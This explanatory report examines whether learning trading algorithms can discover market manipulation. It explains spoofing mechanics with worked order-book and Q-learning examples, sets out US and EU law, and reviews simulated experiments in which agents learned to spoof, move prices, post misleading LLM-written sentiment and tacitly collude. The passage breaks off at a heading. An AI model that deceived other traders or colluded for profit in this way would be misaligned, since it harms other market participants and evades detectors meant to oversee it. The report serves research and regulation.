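# Can trading algorithms learn to manipulate real markets? The experiments so far and the market data still needed

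## What market manipulation is, how trading algorithms learn, and what feasible means

Market manipulation means trading or communicating in a way that gives others a false picture of supply, demand or value, or that holds a price at an artificial level. The rules against it developed in response to human offenders, such as the promoter who talks up a worthless share before selling it, or the trader who places orders she hopes nobody will accept. Computer programs now do much of the trading on exchanges, and some of them learn how to trade by trying things and repeating what makes money. In simulated markets, several such programs, told only to make money, have learned conduct that would probably count as manipulation if a person had planned it. This report calls such conduct autonomous manipulation, meaning manipulation that a trading system arrives at without a person having designed, requested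 or intended it.

Researchers have not settled whether trading algorithms learn to manipulate real markets, mostly because they lack data. The experiments use artificial traders in artificial markets, and public data from real markets contain orders and trades but not the software that chose them. Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at Michigan who worked on some of the experiments, acknowledges in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (2025) that empirical researchers cannot directly observe the strategy behind a real transaction. People therefore tend to confuse the claim that learning algorithms could manipulate a real market with the claim that they are doing so, though the first could easily be true and the second false.

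### A small order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Here is one for an invented share.

| Price | Shares wanted (bids) | Shares on offer (asks) |
|---|---|---|
| $100.03 | | 300 |
| $100.02 | | 200 |
| $100.01 | | 100 |
| $99.99 | 100 | |
| $99.98 | 200 | |
| $99.97 | 300 | |

The best ask is $100.01 and the best bid is $99.99. The two-cent difference is the spread, and the midpoint, $100.00, is what traders usually mean by "the price".

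A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose she bids for 100 shares at $99.99 and offers 100 shares at $100.01. If one customer sells to her and another buys from her, she makes $2 and is left with no stock. But if customers only sell to her, she risks a loss. Having bought 100 shares at $99.99, she is down $9 if the price falls to $99.90 before she finds a buyer. Market makers therefore watch how much stock they hold and constantly change their quotes, which means cancelling orders. As a result, a search for deceptive orders that looks for cancelled ones will mostly turn up market makers.

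Price impact is the amount by which an order moves the price. Suppose someone wants to buy 250 shares at once. She buys the 100 offered at $100.01 and 150 of the 200 offered at $100.02, paying an average of $100.016 a share. Her purchase mechanically raises the best ask to $100.02 and the midpoint by half a cent. Other traders who see the purchase then move their own quotes, because the buyer may know something they don't. They may also do this when they see a large order that has not traded, since a big bid looks like demand.

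### Spoofing, trade-based manipulation and tacit collusion

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders misread supply or demand. The United States banned it by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) recounts. The law firm Milbank describes the usual sequence in *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*. The spoofer places a series of sell orders above the best ask, which makes the price look ready to fall. Other sellers then lower their asks, and the spoofer buys more cheaply than she otherwise could.

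On the book above, she might offer to sell 2,000 shares at $100.03. This raises the number of shares on offer from 600 to 2,600, while buyers want only 600. Assume that everyone else responds by lowering their quotes two cents. She buys 100 shares at $99.99, withdraws her offer, and waits for the quotes to drift back. Then she does the reverse with a 2,000-share bid at $99.97, the others raise their quotes two cents, and she sells her 100 shares at $100.01. Her $2 profit comes entirely from the assumed reaction. If a real buyer for 1,000 shares had arrived while her sell order stood, that buyer would have taken the 600 cheaper shares and then 400 of hers, which she never wanted to sell.

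Trade-based manipulation means moving a price through real purchases or sales to profit from those who react to the move. For example, the buyer of 250 shares at $100.016 may attract positive-feedback investors (people who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen). If they push the best bid up to $100.05 with enough demand for her whole holding, she sells to them and makes $8.50. If nobody follows, she has to sell to the original bidders, 100 shares at $99.99 and 150 at $99.98, and loses $8.00. Every order she sent was real, and in the record she looks like someone who bought and then changed her mind.

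In a similar form of manipulation, the trader profits outside the order book. Many contracts settle at a benchmark, a reference price calculated from market trades. If the same trader also holds a contract on 10,000 shares that gains as the benchmark rises, a half-cent rise earns her $50, which more than covers the $8 loss. The experiments by Rauterberg, Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman are about this form of manipulation.

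In tacit collusion, rivals keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. If two market makers trade the invented stock, either could quote $99.99 and $100.01. But each learns that undercutting the other starts a price war, so both settle at $99.97 and $100.03, and customers pay a spread of six cents instead of two. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that simulated traders reached similar above-competitive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent", though these traders were speculators with private information, not market makers.

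Collusion is a different wrong from manipulation. The two market makers have deceived nobody, because their quotes are genuine and anyone may trade on them. Their customers have lost the benefit of competition, so the law that most naturally applies is competition law, where the traditional test is whether there was an agreement. Spoofing harms people by making them believe something false, and one trader can do it alone, whereas collusion takes at least two. However, a spread that rivals hold wide could, on a generous reading, count as a price at an "artificial level", a phrase from the definition of manipulation in European law.

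Researchers study manipulation and collusion together because the methods overlap. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of a paper they wrote with Wolf-Georg Ringe, Azzutti and Stiehl point out that researchers in computational finance and competition economics had been working in parallel on the same family of learning algorithms, the first group to build good traders and the second to see whether pricing software colludes. Both groups also have to deal with cases where no human decided to manipulate or collude. But a result about collusion isn't evidence that spoofing is profitable, or vice versa, because the two depend on quite different behaviour by the other traders.

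### How a trading algorithm learns

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. The designer chooses what the system can observe, what it can do and what counts as reward (usually profit, for a trading system), but doesn't choose the strategy it learns.

Q-learning is a simple form of it, and many of the experiments use it or a descendant. The system keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a situation and an action. After each action it corrects one entry:

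$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation the system was in, $a$ is the action it took, and $Q(s,a)$ is the table's current estimate of the total reward that action will lead to, with later rewards counting for less. The system immediately received the reward $r$ and moved to situation $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate for any action $a'$ available there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket is what the action now seems to be worth minus the table's earlier estimate.

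Now let a system hold 100 shares that it has to sell, and give it three actions. The entry for selling at once is 2.00, for waiting 1.50, and for posting a large bid and withdrawing it a moment later 1.00. It happens to try the large bid. The exchange charges 10 cents for the messages, so $r = -0.10$. Other traders have meanwhile raised their quotes, and in this new situation the table's best entry, for selling at once, is 4.00. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ the update is

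$$1.00 + 0.1 \times \left[-0.10 + 0.9 \times 4.00 - 1.00\right] = 1.00 + 0.1 \times 2.50 = 1.25$$

The action lost money immediately, but its entry still rose because it led to a state from which the system could profit. If the same thing happens five times and the other entries don't change, the entry reaches 2.02 and exceeds the entry for selling immediately. With more repetition it approaches 3.50. From then on, the system routinely posts and withdraws large bids. Nothing in the table represents deception or other traders' beliefs, and the code contains only the update rule.

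Small changes to the design make the result disappear. If $\gamma$ is zero, only the immediate reward counts, and the entry falls towards −0.10. If the table does not distinguish the raised market from the ordinary one, the best next entry is 2.00 instead of 4.00. The entry then rises no higher than 1.70, and the system keeps selling immediately. Rewarding profit is therefore not enough for a learner to find spoofing. The learner must also give weight to future rewards, and its inputs must let it distinguish the situations its own orders create.

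The system also has to try the large bid before it can learn what the bid does. If it always picked the action with the highest entry, which is called exploitation, it would have kept selling at once and never tried the bid. Exploration means sometimes taking an action that does not look best, commonly by acting at random a small share of the time, such as 5 per cent. With three actions, the large bid then comes up at random about once in every 60 visits to the situation, so the five tries needed to change the system's behaviour take about 300 visits on average. A simulator gets through 300 visits quickly and at no cost, but in a real market each of those experiments puts money at risk.

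A real order book can be in far too many states to list in a table, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the entries. Rauterberg and his co-authors trained their benchmark traders with two versions of this method. The first, a deep Q-network, picks from a fixed set of actions, much as in the example. The second, deep deterministic policy gradient, uses two networks. The actor chooses from a continuous range, such as any order size, and the critic estimates how good the choice was. Both versions learned to trade heavily and at a loss to shift the benchmark. David Byrd had already reported a similar result for deceptive orders in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), where a simple profit-maximising trader in a simulated stock market settled on spoofing as its best strategy.

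### Manipulation that nobody intended

Two hypothetical trading systems place identical orders at the same times, to the millisecond. Each offers to sell 100 shares at $100.02 and simultaneously bids for 500 at $99.98. In each case, other traders see the bid, conclude that demand is strong, and raise their quotes, and one of them buys the 100 shares. Each system cancels its bid 300 milliseconds after placing it.

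The first system manages a market maker's inventory. It would have bought the 500 shares, but a purchase in a related fund used up its risk limit, so it cancelled the bid. The second system has learned from experience, as in the worked update, that placing and then cancelling a large bid raises the price at which it sells its 100 shares. Its owner told it to make a profit and has never heard of spoofing. Is the second system manipulating the market, and if so, how does it differ from the first?

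The two systems look the same in the exchange's record for this stock, but they would have acted differently in other circumstances. If a seller had accepted the bid, the first system would have got shares it could use, while the second would have got a position it had learned to avoid. If other traders had ignored the bid, the first system would still have placed it, while the second would have stopped after enough failed trials. A workable description of spoofing by a machine, which doesn't depend on guilt, is that the system sends the order because other traders will misread it. Applying this description requires access to the system itself, or at least to its history across many situations. Some cases will also be mixed. A market maker's algorithm might learn that a large bid helps it sell unwanted stock, in which case the same order both manages its stock and misleads other traders.

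Under United States law, whether trading counts as manipulation depends mainly on what the trader intended. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, as given in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), bans raising or depressing a share price through a series of transactions "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell. Section 9(a)(1), in the official text at GovInfo, likewise requires a purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance. For futures and swaps, the Commodity Exchange Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". A court document in *CFTC v. Oystacher*, hosted by Justia, quotes the view of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, that a violation requires intent "beyond recklessness" and that cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade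 is not a violation.

Under that reading the first system is not manipulating the market, which is surely right. The second system probably isn't either, since its owner did not intend to cancel anything and it is doubtful whether a table of numbers can intend. The case against the owner is not much easier to make if the owner is a company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* notes that corporate criminal liability in the United States depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. (Scienter is the legal term for a guilty state of mind.) In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the securities lawyer Joe Hall observes that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who intends to mislead the market.

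American law does not always require intent. The statute that bans spoofing also bans two other practices, and the CFTC's 2013 guidance sets a lower standard for each. Disorderly trading in the closing period, when the exchange fixes the settlement price, requires only recklessness, meaning conduct so careless that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of what they were doing. Buying at a price above the best available offer requires no intent, although the agency adds that it would not pursue someone for a single accident. So a futures trading firm that saw its algorithm move settlement prices in testing, and then switched it on near the close, might well be reckless even without intent. The firm would face less legal risk if the algorithm spoofed at noon, because spoofing requires intent.

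Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an abnormal or artificial level. As adopted in 2014, this clause does not require intent. To avoid liability under it, a trader must show both legitimate reasons and conformity to an accepted market practice. Article 12 expressly names cancelled orders and algorithmic strategies. Knowledge matters in some neighbouring clauses, such as the one on spreading false information, which applies to a person who "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false.

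The European test is a much better fit for the second system. Its bid for 500 shares signalled demand that did not exist, which can be called misleading without proof of a culpable state of mind. But the first system, the market maker, sent the same signal to the same traders, so a test based on effects alone would have to condemn both systems or neither. The market maker is cleared because it would have bought the shares when it placed its bid, and that is a fact about the trader rather than the market. The European test therefore doesn't require intent to deceive, but it cannot entirely ignore the reasons behind an order.

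The rest of the European Union's regulation supports this. Its first annex lists warning signs for examining orders and states that these signs do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, allows an authority to find an infringement despite a trader's defence if the authority establishes an illegitimate reason behind the orders.

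Azzutti and Stiehl are more pessimistic than this comparison suggests. They argue that liability based on intent and causation may stop working altogether once an autonomous, opaque algorithm makes the decisions, and they apply this criticism to market abuse rules in general. Their argument about intent is persuasive, at least for the United States. Causation looks easier to establish, because a court can in principle ask what prices would have done without the order, even if it never learns why the algorithm sent it. Azzutti's later dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), sorts cases by the degree of human involvement. An AI system may be the victim of someone else's manipulation, cause harm by accident, be knowingly used as a tool, or commit the misconduct autonomously. Only the last case is at issue here, and it does not include a trader who programs a spoofing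 routine. Azzutti recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, which would make the owner's state of mind matter less.

Rauterberg describes the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would drop the scienter requirement for anyone who deploys an AI system that breaks the securities laws, unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Rauterberg reads this as, in effect, a negligence standard. The second system's owner would then have to answer whether she tested for such violations, which evidence can settle.

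A system can mislead other traders for profit, and cause them the same losses, whether or not the local law classifies this as manipulation. Legal differences do, however, affect which cases reach court. Where a case depends on intent, prosecutors have good reason to choose defendants who left incriminating messages, and an algorithm that learned to spoof without help leaves none. A lack of court cases about autonomous manipulation is therefore weak evidence that it does not occur.

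### Five levels of feasibility

"Feasible" covers a lot of ground in this debate. It helps to split it into five claims of rising strength.

| Level | Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The idea is coherent | A description with no contradiction in it |
| 2 | It pays in a model | A calculation under stated assumptions |
| 3 | A system learns it in a simulator | Repeated training runs |
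| 4 | A system can learn it in a live market | A trial with real orders, or a documented case |
| 5 | It occurs at a measurable rate | Records that tie conduct to algorithms across many firms |

Evidence for one level is not evidence for the next, because something new can go wrong at every step. A coherent strategy may not be profitable. The spoofer makes her $2 only if other traders move their quotes by two cents, and if they have learned to distrust large orders far from the best price, she earns nothing and still pays the fees. A learner may miss a profitable strategy if it explores too little or cannot tell the relevant situations apart. A system that learns to manipulate a simulated market may not learn to do so in a real one, where traders may be far less gullible and no firm could afford as many mistakes. Even if a system could learn to manipulate a live market, it might rarely do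 so, because firms filter such orders out or seldom let a learning algorithm choose orders unsupervised. Azzutti and Stiehl noted that trading systems were still mostly hybrids of human and machine.

Inferring a lower level of feasibility from a higher one is safer than the reverse. If autonomous manipulation occurs at some measurable rate, then algorithms can learn it in a live market. But a high rate of spoofing in general would not be enough evidence, because people also spoof, both directly and with programs written for the purpose.

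Authors often switch between the levels without seeming to notice. Rauterberg says his own group's studies "suggest that the problem is serious and imminent", but a few pages later he calls the two trained algorithms two distinct "proofs" of a possibility. The second description is the accurate one, because the experiments show that a system can learn benchmark manipulation in a simulator. They show this with two methods different enough that a quirk of one algorithm is an unlikely explanation. "Imminent" is a prediction about live markets. Supporting it requires knowing which firms use such methods, how they supervise them and what opponents the algorithms face, and no simulation can provide that information.

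Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse, by assuming that manipulation by learning systems is rare because nobody has published a rate. Calculating a rate requires a count of manipulative episodes by learning systems and a count of the learning systems in use. Outsiders don't have either count yet, so the lack of a published rate is very little evidence of whether the true rate is high or low.

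## The case that the risk is real: single algorithms that discover manipulation

People who take the risk seriously usually start from a firm with no bad intentions. Byrd imagines a responsible developer who feeds market data to a learning program, lets it place and cancel orders at various prices, and hopes it will find a profitable strategy. If the program can use those orders to deceive other traders, and doing so pays better than the alternatives, a program rewarded only for profit will tend to do it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo argue in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) that where a market already offers an opportunity for profitable manipulation, a learning algorithm can find it from data, without any theory of how prices move. Nobody making this case claims that learning makes manipulation profitable where it wasn't before.

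An experiment supports this argument only if the program discovered the manipulation itself. Some experiments rewarded manipulation directly, and others offered it as a ready-made action. Only experiments that give the program ordinary orders and a profit goal can show discovery.

### Experiments that supply the manipulation

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trains three kinds of trader (a cautious arbitrageur, a trend-follower and a "manipulator") on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All three can buy, sell or hold. The manipulator gives little weight to the future and gets a bonus for every change of position. The bonus stands in for front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order) and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity).

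This produces a program with a reason to trade a lot. It cannot manipulate anything because, as the paper acknowledges, its trades don't affect the historical prices it trades at. The paper's finding that manipulators go through few but long spells of stress is about losses in the program's own portfolio, not the market. The finding also rests on one training run per configuration and a visual reading of the graphs.

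*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) includes manipulation among the actions given to the trader. The market is a small grid, and each cell stands for a portfolio of two futures contracts. Prices are rising, so the trader's target is the cell with the most contracts. An obstacle in one cell represents a contract that is hard to buy at that moment. The trader can buy or sell either contract honestly, or choose a "manipulative" version of any of these four moves, which can shift the obstacle to another cell. Each move between cells has a reward of −1, and reaching the target has a reward of +1. From one starting cell, the manipulator needs two steps and the honest trader needs four, so it is unsurprising that manipulation was optimal there.

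The researchers found this using value iteration, which computes the best action in every cell from a complete description of the rules, so the program didn't learn it by trial and error. They say they chose this grid partly because manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex one. They therefore calculated that spoofing is profitable under favourable assumptions, which is the second of the five levels of feasibility.

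The study is more useful on deterrence. Raising the penalty for a manipulative move to 4.53 left only honest moves optimal. Making manipulation unreliable worked less well. Manipulation stayed optimal in several cells even when it shifted the obstacle only a tenth of the time. But a penalty can influence a learning program only if it is applied during training, and Byrd points out that real penalties often come years after the trading.

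### Spoofing from ordinary orders

Byrd did not reward the algorithm for manipulation or give it a manipulative action to choose. His simulated stock market contained 500 traders who placed random orders around a private valuation, 500 who compared the market price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Only these 10 read the order book, so they were the only traders a deceptive order could mislead.

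The learner could do six things: buy a fixed quantity immediately, post a bid slightly below the current price, sell its holding, cancel its open orders, cancel and repost the bid, or do nothing. Its reward was the dollar gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It used Q-learning, and its input was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held stock and whether the price had moved since its last order.

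Byrd first checked that spoofing could be profitable in his simulated market. A spoofer he wrote by hand earned an average of $88,985 a day, while a fixed honest strategy earned $517. He then ran a learner that could only buy, sell and wait, and it made $405. The learner with all six actions trained for ten simulated days and then earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the bid size Byrd allowed. It took most of this money from the fast traders.

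High profits alone don't prove spoofing, so Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it. The network scores 20 consecutive actions by one trader from 0 to 1 for how much they resemble spoofing, based only on whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. On about half a million new sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. The task was easy, though, because the network only had to tell one hand-written spoofer from three types of stylised trader. The learner with all six actions had an average score of 0.755. A spoofer following fixed rules scored 0.842, and the learner that could not cancel orders scored almost zero.

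The learner had to find the right sequence of actions, which is a smaller discovery than inventing the spoofing scheme. Each action on its list is ordinary, and the reward favoured one combination over another only through profit. But the list was short, and it included "cancel and repost the bid", which is just what a spoofer needs to keep a bid close to the market without letting it trade. Byrd also chose the size of the bids. Even so, finding the sequence is enough for a well-meaning developer to end up with a spoofing program.

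*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (2024), Warlick's short account of a student project supervised by Byrd, reports on a deep Q-network in the same simulator, which can take in prices directly instead of yes-or-no facts. The network also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders, but it often learned to make money without spoofing. Warlick suspects this was because it could infer more about how the simulated market worked. If so, better learners may sometimes find honest profits that simpler ones miss. To support the argument that a learner will "tend to" find manipulation, we would need to know how often learners do so, which Warlick does not report.

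### Steering the learner away from spoofing

Byrd also used his detector during training, to discourage the learner from spoofing. He tried two methods. In reward shaping, he reduced the reward for a profitable trade in proportion to the detector's score:

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the score of the learner's last 20 actions. A trade that looked exactly like spoofing earned nothing. In action reranking, the program added each possible next action to the recent history, scored the result with the detector, and made high-scoring actions less likely to be chosen.

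| Trader | Average spoofing score | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 |
| Spoofing by fixed rules | 0.842 | $48,627 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell and wait | 0.000 | $405 |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| The same, with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 |

Both methods reduced the spoofing score by at least 90% and the learner's profit by about two-thirds. The loss of profit may be larger, because the $61,764 baseline comes from runs with bids of 2,500 shares, and the unguided learner made almost twice as much with bids of 1,500. Both methods also eliminated the unguided learner's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when someone accepted its deceptive bids.

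The guided learners still earned around forty times as much as the honest rules, and Byrd concludes that they made respectable profits without learning to spoof. However, the fast traders lost $1,654 on average alongside the honest rules and $83,964 alongside the learner with action reranking. The guided learner may have found legitimate profits that the honest rules missed, or it may have found a way to mislead the fast traders that the detector did not recognise. Reward shaping rewards any profitable conduct with a low score, including manipulation that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that his method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and his figures don't show which explanation is right.

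### Moving the price with real trades

Spoofing works only on traders who read the order book, but trade-based manipulation can work on traders who look only at past prices. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) reports trade-based manipulation by a program with an even shorter list of actions. The program could buy one share, sell one share or wait, 800 times per simulated session, and its goal was profit. The other 900 traders each weighed the stock's fundamental value, its recent price trend and a random element.

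Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with random schedules of 800 actions. In each generation, it keeps the most profitable schedules, replaces many of the others with combinations of those, and makes random changes. With 10,000 schedules and 1,500 generations, the search took 15 million simulated sessions.

In the winning schedule, the program bought heavily near the start, which raised the price. The other traders bought in response and pushed the price further, above the stock's fundamental value, and the program sold its shares at a profit. Mizuta then repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades. This time the program mostly bought because the stock was below its fundamental value, and no manipulation appeared.

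Developers usually evaluate trading programs by backtesting, which calculates what the program would have earned at historical prices. As Mizuta points out, a program that learns this way cannot discover that its own orders move the market. The general argument therefore holds only if manipulation is profitable in training as well as in the market where the program will eventually trade.

Mizuta ran the search only once. Every session used the same random numbers, so the winning strategy is a list of 800 actions fitted to one session, and nobody can test it on another. He argues, fairly, that one success is enough to show that discovery is possible. But it doesn't show how easily a program would make the discovery, which he leaves to future work.

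Tsaknaki and colleagues did away with the other traders altogether. In their model a formula moves the price after each trade:

$$f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

Here $v$ is the amount traded, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the effect. The exponent $\delta$ makes large trades move the price less per share than small ones. The researchers set it to 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one sale of the same total size lowers it. A trader can buy in small pieces, each at a slightly higher price, and then sell everything in one block. Each trade also has a cost that grows with the square of its size, which limits this strategy.

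The learner had to begin and end with no shares, so it could expect a profit only by moving the price. Its inputs were the time, its holding and the current price. After 500 practice rounds of 21 steps each, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell in the last. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the price formula but had to estimate the numbers in it from simulated trades.

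The learner made a reliable profit only when volatility, meaning the size of the random price movements, was far below the level that the researchers treat as realistic. At that level, which they derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, neither the learner nor the best strategies calculated with full knowledge of the market made a profit distinguishable from chance. At less than a fifth of that level, the learner made a small but statistically significant profit and beat the conventional method, even when the conventional method had ten times as much data. When volatility was lower still, the conventional method won if it had the larger data set.

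The published reward also raises doubts about what the algorithm learned about price impact. The reward is $r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$, where $S_t$ is the price and $\kappa$ sets the trading cost. This formula credits the learner with the price of every share it buys, although buying costs money. The researchers observe that this makes buying the best choice at each step, and that the learner sells first if they reverse the sign. The learner might therefore make a run of purchases followed by a compulsory sale even if trades had no lasting effect on the price. The formula can't fully explain the learner's behaviour, because at any ordinary share price it favours the largest trades allowed, and the learner's trades became smaller during training. A control run with the price impact switched off, like Mizuta's, would show how much of the pattern depends on price impact.

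The benchmark traders of Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman also discovered manipulation, since the researchers gave them a motive to manipulate but didn't show them how. Benchmark manipulation is probably the easiest form to learn. A trade affects the benchmark as soon as the calculation includes it, whether or not other traders react, whereas a spoofer earns nothing until another trader is fooled by the false order.

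### Posts as well as orders

A trading program that can write social media posts has another way to influence prices. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, the learner chooses both how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a post about the stock should be. A language model then writes the post. A second trader reads a sample of posts about once a minute, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades with the prevailing sentiment. Both traders send their orders to a simulated exchange that replays real Nasdaq orders for nine securities. The learner's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

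This design falls between giving the learner a ready-made manipulative action and giving it only ordinary orders. Nobody told the learner to mislead anyone, but its choice of tone could benefit it only by swaying the other trader, so it only had to learn when to use each tone.

With posts, the learner's average profit rose by half, from about $533 to $803 per session, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. The trader who read the posts lost about $2.50 more per session, an increase of 14 per cent. If the extra $270 is real, almost all of it came from the replayed historical orders, and only about 1 per cent came from the trader the posts were meant to mislead. That could happen if the misled trader moved the price slightly and the learner then traded with everyone else at the better price.

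The increase could also be luck. Each condition had only about 20 sessions per security, and results typically varied by well over a thousand dollars between sessions. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the increase at about 1.4 standard errors, which is well within the range of chance. This calculation treats the sessions as independent, and comparing matching sessions might give a clearer answer.

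The learner was also scored on the same hour of trading it trained on. When it traded alone, it made a little over $500 on average in that hour but only $20 in a later half-hour. The experiment is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than Byrd's spoofing result, where the learner earned far more than the honest strategies on days it had not trained on.

### How far the discoveries reach

The experiments establish the third level of feasibility, which is that a program designed only to maximize profit can learn to manipulate a simulated market. Byrd's spoofing result is the strongest support, and Mizuta's control run is the clearest evidence that the program's training has to include its own effect on prices. The general finding probably doesn't depend on the learning technique.

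Whether manipulation is profitable depends on how the simulated market responds. Spoofing was profitable because ten traders relied on the order book, and misleading posts could be profitable only because one trader trusted what it read. Mizuta's program needed traders who followed trends, and the learner of Tsaknaki and colleagues needed a formula that moved the price in a particular way. None of the manipulated traders could learn, so they kept reacting in the same way however often it cost them money. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* proposes letting the trader who reads the posts learn as well, and measuring how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores them.

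## The case that the risk is real: algorithms that coordinate without communicating

Byrd's spoofer and Mizuta's trend-exploiting program were each the only learner in their market. On an exchange where several firms use learning algorithms, each algorithm would learn from prices that the others help to set. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have simulated this in two studies. In the first, informed speculators learn to compete less hard, which is tacit collusion. In the second, they learn a form of trade-based manipulation in which they push a price up together and sell to the people who follow it.

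The method builds on 2020 experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which Q-learning programs that set prices for competing products learned to keep them high. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the first study in July 2025 without peer review. At the time, Dou and colleagues had been invited to revise it for the *American Economic Review*.

### Two speculators who know the value

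The first study simulates a market in an asset that lasts for a single period, like an option on its last day. The asset's value is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Four kinds of trader take part in every period:

- Informed speculators know the value before they trade, as a hedge fund with unusually good data might.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons that have nothing to do with the value.
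- Information-insensitive investors look only at the price. They buy more the further it falls below 1 and sell more the further it rises above 1, whatever the asset is really worth this time. Dou and colleagues have in mind pension funds that hedge, and small investors who trade on price charts.
- The market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and the noise traders but cannot tell the two apart. It sets a price that keeps its own stock small and stays close to the value.

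In the main experiments the information-insensitive investors respond so strongly to the price that the market maker mostly just balances orders. Each unit that a speculator or noise trader buys then raises the price by about 0.002. A speculator's profit in one period is

$$\pi = (v - p)\,x$$

where $v$ is the value, $p$ is the price and $x$ is the size of the order, negative for a sale. A larger order earns the gap between value and price on more units, but it also narrows the gap, both for the speculator who sent it and for any rival.

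Each speculator is a Q-learning algorithm that chooses its order based on three numbers: this period's value, last period's value and last period's price. Its table has an entry for each combination of these numbers and an order size. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, that makes 46,500 entries. The algorithm never sees another speculator's orders, cannot send messages, and has no information that a rival exists. In the baseline there are two speculators with identical settings, including a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.01. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, each continuing until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

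### Competition, a cartel and the scale between them

The researchers compare the algorithms with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each speculator chooses the order that is best for itself given what the other does (a Nash equilibrium). In the cartel benchmark, the speculators act like a single firm and split the order that is best for both. If the asset is worth 2 this period, 1 above its average, and the noise traders are left out, the formulas give the following results.

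| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 and 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| One competes while the other holds back | 167 and 125 | 1.58 | 69.4 and 52.1 |

Both traders are better off if both hold back, but either can gain 6.9 immediately by trading more. If this makes them both compete afterwards, each earns 6.9 less in every period the competition lasts. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 therefore loses overall by trading more if the competition lasts two periods or more.

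Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the algorithms' average profit $\pi^C$ lies between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the cartel profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta^C = \frac{\pi^C - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), the algorithms scored about 0.75 when there was very little noise trading. With two speculators, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than competitors do, so a score of 0.75 means roughly 10 per cent more profit than under competition.

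Each algorithm chooses from 15 order sizes, ranging from just below the cartel amount to just above the competitive amount. Two traders who picked from these sizes at random would score about 0.68, by a calculation from the published formulas, so a score of 0.75 is hardly evidence of collusion by itself. Better evidence comes from how the algorithms react to each other, and from what happens when the researchers stop them from reacting.

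### Punishment set off by a price

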